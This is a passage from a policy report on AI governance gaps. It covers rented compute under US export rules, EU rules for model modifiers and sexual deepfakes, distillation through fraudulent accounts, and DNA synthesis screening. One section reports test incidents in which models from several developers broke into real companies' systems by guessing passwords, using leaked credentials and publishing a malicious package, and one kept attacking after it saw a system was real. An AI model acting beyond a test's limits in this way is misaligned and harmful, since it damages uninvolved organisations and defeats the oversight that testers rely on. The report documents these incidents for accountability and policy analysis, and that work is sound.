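With 16-bit numbers, an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000 is a peak of 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, the rate is 3.0 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, which gives about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. The table applies this rate to some models and legal thresholds from earlier sections.

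| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 5.5 × 10²³ | 21 days |
| Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 116 days |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 162 days |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 386 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4 years |
| Threshold in the American state laws | 10²⁶ | 10.6 years |

A Chinese developer that stays just below the line at one data centre can therefore train a model the size of Kimi K2 in about four months. Reaching the EU's threshold for systemic risk would take more than a year, far longer than leading developers usually spend on a training run. Training with 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek did for much of its arithmetic, could shorten these times by up to half, while trial runs and failed experiments would add to them.

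The line permits much more than slow pre-training. The earlier distillation example, in which a 32-billion-parameter model learns from a billion tokens of a stronger model's answers, would take 758 H100s about 11 minutes. At a tenth of their theoretical maximum, the same chips could also run a 70-billion-parameter model to produce around 46 billion tokens a day, enough for a substantial commercial service or a great deal of synthetic training data.

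The known rentals were much larger. If INF Tech's 2,300 chips were B200s, they amounted to about 83 million TPP, seven times the threshold. Tan reports an argument that such a cluster could fine-tune frontier models but is orders of magnitude too small to train new ones. That is true of the very largest runs, such as the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI tentatively estimates for Grok 4, but not of the efficient models that Chinese developers have been releasing. At 40% utilisation, the cluster could match DeepSeek-V3.2's training compute in 24 days and reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 56. Tencent's 15,000 B200s could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in less than nine days.

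### Arrangements that stay outside

The new rule depends on an amount of computing power, while BIS now reads the 2023 control on chips for Chinese companies as depending on a share. That control applies when a covered company is the main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of its computing power. The table compares the two using invented cases.

| Chinese-owned customers rent | New rule | 2023 control, as BIS reads it |
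|---|---|---|
| All 500 H100s in a small data centre in Japan | Below the line | Covered |
| 10,000 of 100,000 H100s in a large one | Covered | Not covered |
| 80 H100s each, for ten unrelated start-ups, out of 5,000 | Covered, if BIS adds them up | Not covered |
| 700 H100s from each of four unrelated operators with 5,000 apiece | Below the line at each | Not covered |
| 10,000 H100s in Virginia | Not covered | Not covered |

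The third and fourth rows show a drawback of measuring by data centre instead of by customer. WilmerHale says BIS counts the access that covered companies receive at one data centre or a linked group, which suggests a combined total. If so, ten unrelated small start-ups would trigger a licence requirement with 800 chips, while a single company could use 2,800 without one.

Those 2,800 chips could perform 10²⁵ operations in about 105 days if they worked together efficiently. For one training run, they would have to exchange updates constantly, which is slow over a distance. Doing so might make the four sites "linked", though it is unclear whether a link would count if the customer set it up alone. A company can do other work without connecting the sites, such as generating synthetic data at one, testing models at another and serving customers from the remaining two. Unless the operators share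 customer records, none of them will see the total. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves covered customers, so the definition of a link will also affect how honest companies design their networks.

Aggregate TPP also measures computing speed, not use over time, and the rule does not appear to set a minimum rental period. A customer who rents 758 H100s for an hour exceeds the threshold with about 10²¹ FLOP of computation, while one who rents 700 for five years stays below it with 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than it took to train Llama 3.1 405B. A rule that counted chip-hours per customer, which providers already record for billing, would track training compute more closely.

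Data centres in the United States are the largest omission. A chip installed in Virginia has not been exported, and BIS has few tools for restricting how it is used. Tan had warned that closing only the foreign route would encourage Chinese firms to rent from American data centres, and thinks some probably do so already, though there is little information about it. Chinese firms seem to prefer other countries because the US government can gather intelligence more easily at home. If so, some customers displaced from foreign data centres will move to American ones, where officials can watch them, and others will look elsewhere. The Remote Access Security Act would cover both routes.

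BIS claims jurisdiction over many advanced chips made abroad with American technology, so buying foreign chips does not necessarily put an operator outside the rule. A covered chip stays covered when built into a foreign server, and the rule removes the usual allowance for products with little American content. To avoid the rule, an operator would need chips wholly outside American jurisdiction, which in practice probably means Chinese ones. Tan reports that Chinese suppliers have very few to export for now, so this gap is narrow but likely to widen.

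### The dispute over authority

BIS's authority is strongest over new shipments. It has long required licences for goods based on how the buyer will use them, and a licence requirement for 2,000 B200s bound for a data centre with a large Chinese tenant looks much like those controls. Even Tan, writing six months before the rule, accepted that BIS could restrict foreign cloud services by attaching conditions to chip exports.

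BIS's authority is harder to establish over chips already in a data centre. BIS bases its claim on the regulations' definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change in how someone uses an item. But in a rental the chip stays in the same rack with the same owner, and only the user changes. WilmerHale thinks it is unclear whether existing law lets BIS impose every part of the rule. It points out that BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently believing it needed a new statute, and that Congress described the bill as an expansion of authority. An operator challenging the rule could cite both facts.

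The 90-day requirement seems weakest of all. WilmerHale observes that the rule does not identify which prohibition these licences would lift, or define the "significant" computing that makes one necessary, though BIS seems to have the 12,000,000 threshold in mind. Operators that do not obtain a licence "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster. This threat may make operators comply however a court would rule on the requirement, because an operator that wants NVIDIA's next generation of chips depends on BIS's goodwill and could lose it by refusing to apply.

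The argument about the past depends on the words "for an entity" in the 2023 control, which requires a licence when advanced chips are for an entity with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. BIS's reading has some merit. If an operator builds a data centre for one Chinese tenant and buys the chips to fill it, it has in ordinary English bought them for that tenant. BIS (2023) also says the rule was meant to restrict China's ability to obtain technologies for military modernisation, and renting chips defeats that purpose as much as buying them does.

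The contrary evidence is stronger. The 2023 text did not mention rented computing, and BIS had not withdrawn its advice from 2009 and 2014. When BIS issued the 2023 rule, it also asked for public comments on how it might regulate cloud providers, which suggests it thought further rules might be necessary. As late as May 2026, Tan described the rentals as "perfectly legal" under American law. National Law Review ridicules the idea that companies had been breaking a rule for three years without anyone being able to see it.

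Data-centre operators had at least some warning of the rule. Earlier in November, NVIDIA told them that 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*. BIS announced almost the same threshold days later, so NVIDIA had perhaps learned how officials read the older control. This does not show that an operator signing a contract in 2024 could have known of that reading. Such operators and their suppliers must now decide whether to report themselves for deals their lawyers may have approved.

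### Objections from China and the industry

China objected the day after the announcement. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported in *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) that a Commerce Ministry spokesperson accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security and interfering in normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies, and threatened countermeasures. The Foreign Ministry called the rule an act of "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to the newspaper's *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*.

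The complaint about jurisdiction has some substance. A Malaysian operator serving a Chinese customer from Malaysia may need Washington's permission because of chips it bought years ago. But the United States has long attached conditions to its technology that apply after export, and China restricts its own rare-earth exports. The threat of countermeasures is credible in any case, since China answered the Affiliates Rule with rare-earth controls in 2025 and Washington then suspended the rule.

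Industry objects to cloud controls mostly because of cost and lost customers. Tan describes industry groups as wary of giving BIS sweeping power over an international service. NVIDIA argues that broad access to American computing keeps foreign developers within the American ecosystem. Vetting customers raises a data centre's costs, and an operator that finds the checks too burdensome could eventually switch to Chinese chips. Lawyers who advise the industry have concentrated on the threshold. WilmerHale calls it notably low, and Morrison Foerster urges companies to comment on both the figure and the method of adding up linked sites before the comment period closes on 19 January 2027.

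### Whether to control rentals at all

Supporters of cloud controls argue that if it is dangerous for a Chinese military supplier to own 10,000 H100s, it makes little sense to let the same supplier rent them. Tan adds that unrestricted rentals weaken Washington's bargaining position when it offers chip licences, because a Chinese firm that can rent the best American chips in Malaysia has less reason to want a licence for slightly worse ones at home. Supporters also expect controls to protect American AI companies, because Chinese rivals would take longer to match their models.

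Tan presents the opposing view that the United States can use cloud controls only once. On this view, a sudden loss of rented computing would hurt China most at a moment of real danger, and acting early gives Chinese firms time to build their own supply. This argument assumes an all-or-nothing cut-off. BIS has instead given itself the power to license case by case, so it can approve many rentals now and refuse them later, though the uncertainty alone may push Chinese firms towards domestic chips.

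The American government also loses intelligence under the new rule. American law lets it collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad, so Chinese developers who rent from them may reveal how advanced their work is. Tan considers the value of this intelligence an open question. Its value also depends on who owns the data centre, since a Chinese firm renting from a Malaysian company is presumably harder to watch than one renting from Amazon or Microsoft. Exempting well-supervised American providers might have preserved more of this intelligence, but the rule treats all foreign sites alike.

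The most practical objection is that controls on cloud access are hard to enforce. The US Government Accountability Office has found that hardware exports alone strain BIS's resources, according to Tan, and cloud customers can use shell companies, disguise their location and split their work among several providers. Tan would apply strict customer checks to companies on the Entity List and their affiliates, audit customers whose use passed a compute threshold, and examine licence applications closely only for clusters large enough to train frontier-scale models. The November rule has a much lower compute threshold and covers every company with a Chinese parent, whether or not it is under suspicion. It will catch many more runs on the scale of DeepSeek-V3.2, but BIS will have to use the same procedure for a Chinese bank's fraud-detection system and a university spin-off's chatbot as for a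 military contractor's cluster.

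## People who modify, host or resell access to models

After a developer trains a model, other people can make it more dangerous with very little compute. Someone can fine-tune it to remove its safeguards, and a website can offer the altered version to anyone. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, a reseller can pass on access to customers the developer has turned away. None of this requires a large training run or a shipment of chips, so compute and chip thresholds mostly don't cover it.

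### The one-third rule

The AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, but it does not specify when someone who changes a model becomes the provider of the result. In its guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission took the view that this happens only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test compares the compute used for the change with the compute used to train the original. The modifier becomes a provider if:

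*C*(change) > *C*(original) / 3

For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold is 10²⁴ FLOP. A fine-tune of 10²¹ FLOP uses 0.03% of the original compute and would have to be 1,000 times larger to reach the threshold. It is still not a trivial change, because 10²¹ FLOP is enough to train a model with 32 billion active parameters, such as Kimi K2, on about 5.2 billion tokens, five times as many as in the earlier distillation example.

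If a modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. This usually makes the test stricter. In the example, the threshold falls from 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²², about 30 times lower.

| Change to a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Compute for the change | Share of original | New provider? |
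|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | 10²¹ | 0.03% | No |
| Long further training | 5 × 10²³ | 17% | No |
| Very long further training | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 40% | Yes |
| Further training by someone who cannot estimate the original total | 5 × 10²² | 1.7% | Yes |

A modifier above the threshold has to document only the change, including any new training data, and adopt a copyright policy for that data. If the original model posed systemic risk, the modified model counts as posing systemic risk too, and the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and mitigate the risks. The Commission's reason is that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen the effects of such a large change.

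The Commission set the threshold for modifiers at a third of the original model's training compute because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute when the model is larger. This treats modifiers of large and small models alike, but it gives odd results for the largest models. A third of Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Someone could use 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify that model and stay below the one-third threshold, although a new model trained with the same amount would be above the Act's threshold for systemic risk.

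Because the test is only indicative, a small fine-tune with a large effect could still make someone a provider. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute. A person who has used 10²¹ FLOP would therefore have little reason to check whether they count as a provider.

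The Commission admits that few modifications currently meet its test, which it calls forward-looking. There is a good case for leaving most modifiers alone, since thousands of hobbyists and small firms adapt models harmlessly. But Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who must ensure that a modification too small to meet the test complies with the Act. If nobody updates the documentation, a business that builds on the modified model may be relying on a description of the original.

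### How Article 25 moves duties

Article 25 of the AI Act applies based on what someone does with a system, not how much compute they use. It concerns high-risk systems, such as software for choosing among job applicants. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one already on the market, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system in a way that makes it high-risk.

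Suppose a recruitment agency licenses a general office chatbot and fine-tunes it with 10²¹ FLOP to rank applicants. That is far below the one-third threshold, so the agency is not the provider of the model. But it is the provider of a high-risk system, because it changed the chatbot's purpose.

The company that sold the chatbot then ceases to be the provider of that system under the text in force since July 2026, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It must still help the agency by supplying documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving technical access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Many suppliers will presumably add that condition to their terms, which would leave the agency responsible for a system it cannot fully inspect.

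Article 25 also covers companies that supply a model, tool or service for someone else's high-risk system. They must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and help the provider will need. Publicly available open-source tools are exempt, but open-source general-purpose models are not. It is hard to see how a developer whose model anyone can download would sign an agreement with every firm that uses it.

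These duties will not apply until late 2027 or 2028. In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the supply chain and on substantial modification, according to the think tank CERRE's report *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). Even once the duties apply, a person who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model and posts the result without a high-risk purpose will usually fall outside both Article 25 and the one-third rule.

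### Deepfake models on hosting sites

The website that hosts the altered model is not its provider either, because under the Commission's guidelines a developer who uploads a model to another company's repository remains the provider. This gap can allow a lot of harm even from small models, such as those used to make sexual deepfakes, which are realistic sexual images of real people made without their consent.

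In *Deepfakes on Demand*, an Oxford Internet Institute study, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted models made to depict particular people on two hosting sites, Civitai and Hugging Face. They first collected every model variant on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". These 34,439 variants had been downloaded 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022, an average of about 430 downloads each. Some of the people depicted were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

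The researchers then took 15,349 variants of two popular families of image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, from both sites. They left out copies and rarely downloaded models, and judged each remaining model's purpose from its name and description. They classed 2,081 as deepfake models, 1,884 of them on Civitai and 197 on Hugging Face. About 96% of these depicted women.

These figures measure the supply of models, not the number of sexual images. For ethical reasons the researchers generated no images, and a download does not show what the user made. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" variants were tagged "sexy", and far fewer had an explicit tag. But Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to leave such tags off. The count also excludes privately shared models.

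About 80% of the "Celebrity" variants were made with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. If one layer of the model is a grid of 4,000 by 4,000 parameters (16 million), its adapter might be two strips of 4,000 by 16 (128,000 in total). The computer multiplies the strips together and adds the result to the original grid.

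According to the model descriptions and tutorials that Hawkins and colleagues reviewed, training an adapter can require only 20 images of the person, 24 gigabytes of graphics memory and 15 minutes. If the graphics card performs 10¹⁴ operations a second, it performs 9 × 10¹⁶ operations in 15 minutes, about 370,000 times fewer than the one-third rule's lower fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10²². Any compute threshold low enough to cover this activity would also cover ordinary gaming computers.

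### A ban based on what a system produces

The EU responded by banning systems according to what they produce. During negotiations, the Council and Parliament added the ban to the Commission's proposal to amend the AI Act, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports.

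The ban forbids anyone from putting an AI system on the EU market if its intended purpose is to make realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also covers a general image generator if the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and such output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result that users can get without "significant technical modification". A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

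The ban has no threshold for compute, revenue or users, so it applies to a one-person website as well as to a frontier developer. A large developer's safeguards can matter more than those of a specialised site. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that xAI's chatbot Grok made about three million sexualised images in the 11 days to 8 January 2026, according to 444's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026).

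The hardest question for open-weight models is whether training an adapter counts as a significant technical modification. Training one changes how the model behaves, which suggests that it does, but "significant" seems the wrong word if a hobbyist can do it in 15 minutes. If it counts, responsibility falls mainly on whoever made the adapter, who may be anonymous. Otherwise, the developer of a base model such as Flux could be liable for failing to prevent what other people's adapters produce.

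It is also unclear whether an adapter is an "AI system", since it is a file that does nothing until someone loads it into other software. The preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) mentions open-source releases, so legislators evidently meant to cover some downloadable software. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

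The ban on using such systems is narrower, applying only to a deployer who uses a system to make the forbidden material. The Czech regulator says that a person acting in a purely private capacity is not a deployer, according to Lidovky.cz's *Evropa zpřísňuje boj proti AI. Cílem je porno a falešný obsah* (2026). A pupil who makes a fake nude of a classmate may therefore break other laws without violating this ban.

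### App stores, platforms and payment firms

EU law defines placing a product on the market as making it available there for the first time. An app store or search engine that helps people find an existing product is therefore not an obvious target of the ban on AI systems that create sexualised fakes of people without their consent. The Commission has used the Digital Services Act instead. On the day the ban took effect, it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they had done to keep "nudification" apps from spreading. The answers could lead to an investigation and a fine, but a request for information is not a finding that a company broke the law, as TV3's *ES uždraudė DI sistemas, kurios be žmonių sutikimo kuria seksualizuotas klastotes* notes.

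App stores can also act without a legal order. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind such images, cites an NBC News report that Apple threatened to remove Grok from its store over sexualised deepfakes. This pressure can work quickly on a large company that depends on the store, but it does little against a website that people open in a browser.

The ban does not name payment firms. Bruna Martins dos Santos of the human rights group Witness has called for oversight of the whole distribution chain, including payment services, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Rules for payment firms would be useful because a site that charges for images needs a way to collect the money, even if it keeps changing its web address. Such rules would not affect a free model that runs on the user's own computer.

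The American Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms that carry users' posts have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted, a duty enforced by the Federal Trade Commission. The Act does not require a host to remove the model that produced the image.

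Removal also comes after the harm has begun. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argues that taking content down afterwards or warning users about the risk is not enough. The EU ban is meant to stop harm earlier, but it involves judging a tool by what people might do with it.

### Early signs of an effect

Nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible on the first day of the EU ban, according to the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, as reported by UA.News. One day is too short to judge the law by, but the delay in appointing regulators is more worrying. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not appointed theirs 15 months after the deadline, and 11 other countries had made only temporary appointments.

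Regulators elsewhere have had some success against individual services. Biometric Update's *Nudify apps face the wrath of online safety regulators* reports that a British company withdrew three of the world's most widely used undressing services from Australia after a warning from the country's eSafety Commissioner. The services had been getting about 100,000 visits a month there. The commissioner also warned hosting platforms, and Hugging Face reportedly changed its terms of service. In Britain, the regulator Ofcom fined the company behind one undressing site £50,000 for lacking proper age checks, and the company blocked British users soon after the investigation began.

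These cases show that a regulator can make a known company leave a national market, but not that fewer people made such images, because users could have switched to another service. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, found 181 undressing sites that together drew more than 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026, 444 reports. Such switching is the displacement Goodhart described in banking, and here it takes users almost no effort.

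### Cost, over-removal and screening

Open-source developers object to the cost of complying with rules written with large companies in mind. In February 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, called the EU's code of practice "unworkable" and said it imposed unnecessary burdens on open-source models, according to Mobile World Live's *EU forges ahead with controversial AI laws*. Kaplan was criticising the voluntary code, not the one-third rule. The Commission has since relieved most small modifiers of provider duties. Its guidelines also let developers keep the Act's open-source exemptions while forbidding uses that pose a significant risk to public safety or fundamental rights, provided the restriction is proportionate.

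The ban on sexual deepfakes has no general exemption for open-source releases, so the objection is stronger there. Developers can apply some of the European Union's possible safeguards before release, such as cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse. The list also includes filtering requests and detecting abuse, which developers can't do once the model is running on a stranger's computer. Legislators tried to allow for this by requiring only corrective measures that are reasonable given how the developer released the system, but a small developer still has to guess what a regulator will consider reasonable.

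The number of models makes it hard for hosts to check them all. Hugging Face had more than 1.2 million when Hawkins and colleagues did their study. Spending five minutes on each would take 100,000 hours, or more than 50 years of full-time work for one employee. But a host could start by searching tags and banning the most active uploaders, which would take little effort. The researchers found tens of thousands of deepfake variants through a single tag, and one Civitai user had uploaded 975 of them.

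Easy cases will probably become rarer once hosts look for them, because uploaders can rename their models. Hosts would then need software that inspects the model or its sample images, and such software makes mistakes. The table shows the results of applying a hypothetical screening tool, which catches 95% of deepfake models and wrongly flags 5% of the others, to the Stable Diffusion and Flux variants in the study.

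| | Civitai | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Variants examined | 10,191 | 5,158 |
| Deepfake models among them | 1,884 | 197 |
| Deepfake models the tool would catch | 1,790 | 187 |
| Other models it would wrongly flag | 415 | 248 |
| Share of flags that are right | 81% | 43% |

If a host deleted every model the tool flagged on Hugging Face, more than half of the deleted models would be harmless, because deepfake models were much rarer there. Staff could instead check the 435 flagged models before deleting any, which would take about 36 hours at five minutes each. Over-removal therefore depends largely on whether the host is willing to pay for that review, at least while the number of flags stays this low.

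The law can make hosts less willing to pay for careful review of removal requests. The Take It Down Act protects a platform that removes an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful, and gives the person who posted it no formal procedure for contesting the removal, so deleting on request is the safe choice for the platform. The EU ban is more carefully limited. It excludes cartoons, images of people who do not exist and images made with the subject's explicit consent, and it allows for medical uses. AlgorithmWatch, a digital rights group, supported the ban in its policy brief *Addition to the AI Act* (2026), but wanted a precise definition of consent and a clear assignment of liability so that the ban would not cover legitimate uses.

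Screening also depends on what a host chooses to forbid. At the time of the study, Civitai's policy mainly governed the images on display, so an uploader could advertise a model with innocent pictures even if it was meant for sexual ones. The site was stricter about sexual material involving children. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material, and the researchers found no models for photorealistic depictions of minors. They could have missed disguised ones, but the contrast suggests that Civitai's policy contributed at least as much to the large number of adult deepfake models as the technical limits of screening did.

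### Resold access to closed models

A company that keeps its model's weights private can refuse a customer or close an account, but only if it knows who the customer is. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic said the aim was to improve their own models through distillation, in breach of its terms and regional restrictions. Some of the access came through proxy services, which resell the use of accounts to customers the developer cannot identify.

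Anthropic is making these claims about its competitors, and outsiders cannot check them without the account records. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to the House Select Committee on China, according to Just Security. That gives Anthropic's account some support, though OpenAI also competes with DeepSeek. Anthropic accepts that distillation is a common and legitimate technique, which developers use to make smaller versions of their own models, but it objects to who did it in this case and how they got access.

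The number of exchanges does not show how much the three companies gained. If each answer averaged 1,000 tokens, 16 million answers would total 16 billion tokens. Training a model with 32 billion active parameters on all of them would take about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a three-thousandth of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, however valuable the answers were to the developer.

The complaints reached Congress, but the export rules on computing are poorly suited to the problem. The November 2026 rule counts rented processing power, and someone who pays for Claude's answers receives text, not processing power. The rescinded control on model weights would not have helped either, because the customer never obtains the weights.

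Developers therefore do most of the screening, and they face the same trade-off as banks. Anthropic's figures work out to about 670 exchanges per account, which an ordinary business customer could easily exceed. Requiring developers to identify only their heaviest users would miss many of these accounts, while requiring them to identify everyone would make millions of people prove who they are before using a chatbot.

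A narrower rule could require resellers to identify their customers and pass the information to the developer. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a similar requirement for foreign companies that resell American cloud services, but it has not finalised the proposal. Such a rule would give honest resellers a clear standard and give developers a reason to cut off those that refuse to comply. But unauthorised proxy services already hide their customers from developers, so developers would still have to find these services first.

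## Contributors far from the model, and how far a duty should reach

Resellers and hosts pass models on, but other firms add to a risk without building, selling or distributing any model. Examples include contractors that test models for developers and companies that make DNA to order. The thresholds for compute, chips and developer size do not refer to these firms.

### Tests that reached real companies

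Irregular, a Tel Aviv security firm, tests unreleased models for several leading developers. In a typical test, a model plays an attacker and tries to steal hidden information from a simulated company. Developers often switch off some of the model's safeguards to measure what it could do without them. According to ComplexDiscovery, Irregular operated the test environments from which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached the internet in 2026. Google later disclosed that its Gemini model had done the same.

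| Developer | What happened | When the developer disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three models entered the systems of three organisations, the earliest in April | 30 July |
| OpenAI | A model exploited a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target | 4 August |
| Meta | Muse Spark exploited a vulnerability in another company's systems | 5 August |
| Google | Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May | 18 September, after a press report |

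Google has described its three cases in some detail. According to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, Gemini had to retrieve information from a fictional company in one case, and it guessed a password to the service of a real company with the same name. In the other two, the model searched the web for the company's name, found other firms' login details in public repositories, and used them. Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, said that the model stopped in all three cases and that Google had made sure the affected companies knew. Meta has said less about its case, but a press report cited in Gold (2026), *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, adds that Muse Spark changed something in the other company's internal system.

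Irregular designed the scenarios and ran the networks. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes one test in which the model helped a malicious employee get into a company's database. The firm's engineers invented a name for the company and didn't notice that it matched a little-known real domain. The model's instructions gave that name and the internal addresses of the simulated target. Most runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful the model targeted the real domain, which it could reach because someone had left internet access on by mistake.

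The developers supplied the models and, in Anthropic's case at least, part of the instructions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says its prompt told the model it had no internet access but set no limits on where to look for the hidden information. The models therefore had some reason to treat whatever they found as part of the exercise. But one kept attacking after recognising that a system was real.

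### What each party has admitted

Irregular attributes the choice of name to a human oversight. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, said staff had not set up the isolation controls as intended, and also blamed time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of tests. Lahav called the fix "actually very straightforward", which is reassuring about the future but also means the firm could easily have prevented the intrusions.

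Anthropic accepts a share of the blame. It says either side could have checked for internet access before the tests and monitored the logs during them, and that it will approach the fixes as though the responsibility were its own. Meta attributed the access to a misconfiguration by Irregular and promised a full account once it had the facts. OpenAI (2026) also described a misconfiguration, but said it would review how it and outside testers agree on scope, isolation, stopping conditions and incident reports. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google said it had no need to announce its cases because its safety checks had worked as intended. That is a generous reading, since Gemini stopped only after it had entered the other companies' systems.

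Irregular says that all the disclosures concern one underlying issue from a single test scenario, but Anthropic describes three different scenarios. In one, which involved no matching company name, the model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The accounts are compatible if "issue" means the open internet connection, but then the fault extended beyond one badly named company. Outsiders cannot settle the point because Irregular has published few technical details. A critic told The Record that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader."

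Irregular also says that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Anthropic's figures are similar, with six affected runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. But testers run many simulations. At a rate of one in 10,000, a firm that ran 20,000 would have an 86% chance of at least one intrusion:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

Nobody noticed the activity for months. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected it, and Anthropic found it only because it searched its own records after OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July. Irregular explains that a real attack does not stand out in its logs because they are full of simulated ones. This is a fair point about the content of the logs, but in a test that is supposed to have no internet connection, any traffic to an outside address is a warning, whatever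 the model is doing.

### The duties that already applied

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. Except in certain cases where a model deceives its developer, an incident counts only if it involves death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The law sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A break-in at a small company's database almost certainly does not qualify. The law also requires large developers to describe how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risk, which encourages them to hire testers but places no duty on the testers.

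The EU's AI Act is a closer fit. The provider of a model with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the European Commission, which the Act defines to include serious harm to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The theft of a database of personal information might qualify. But how the duty applies to a model that its developer is still testing and has not yet put on the European market is unclear. Even if the duty does apply, it falls on the provider rather than on Irregular.

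The contractor's duties came from its contracts and from general law. American computer-crime law punishes people who intentionally enter a system without permission, but intent would be hard to prove against a firm that believed its test was sealed. A victim could sue for negligence, though American courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses in such cases. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asked Irregular and three of the developers whether any victim was considering legal action or whether the police had contacted them, and none answered.

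No rule required the parties to disclose the incidents to the public together. Irregular told the developers in late July, but they went public separately over seven weeks (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). A contractor with several clients is the first party able to see that they share a fault, so a duty to notify all of them would naturally fall on the contractor. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes a similar arrangement by contract, in which each test would leave a record of its configuration and a client could later ask whether a newly discovered fault had affected its runs.

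A simple ban on internet access would go too far. Irregular and the UK government's AI Security Institute both argue that some tests need it because real attackers use it. In July, according to OpenAI, the institute deliberately gave models internet access during a test and recorded 19 events in which they went beyond the test's scope. The institute had told the models which systems they could attack but not how they could use the internet. A sensible rule would therefore require the tester to confirm before each run that the connection matches the plan, monitor outgoing traffic, and stop the run if the model exceeds its limits.

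### DNA synthesis as a checkpoint

Before a biological design on a computer can infect anyone, someone has to make the DNA, and most laboratories order it from a commercial supplier. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* therefore describes synthesis as a choke point, a stage that many routes to a dangerous protein have to pass through. The paper concentrates on screening customers' orders.

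Screening software compares the ordered sequence with a database of known pathogens and toxins and flags close matches for review. Suppliers also check who the customer is, whether its institution is legitimate, and whether the stated research makes sense. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that customer checks are necessary because risk depends on the customer and the purpose as well as the sequence. For example, a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order a sequence that a supplier should refuse to sell to a stranger.

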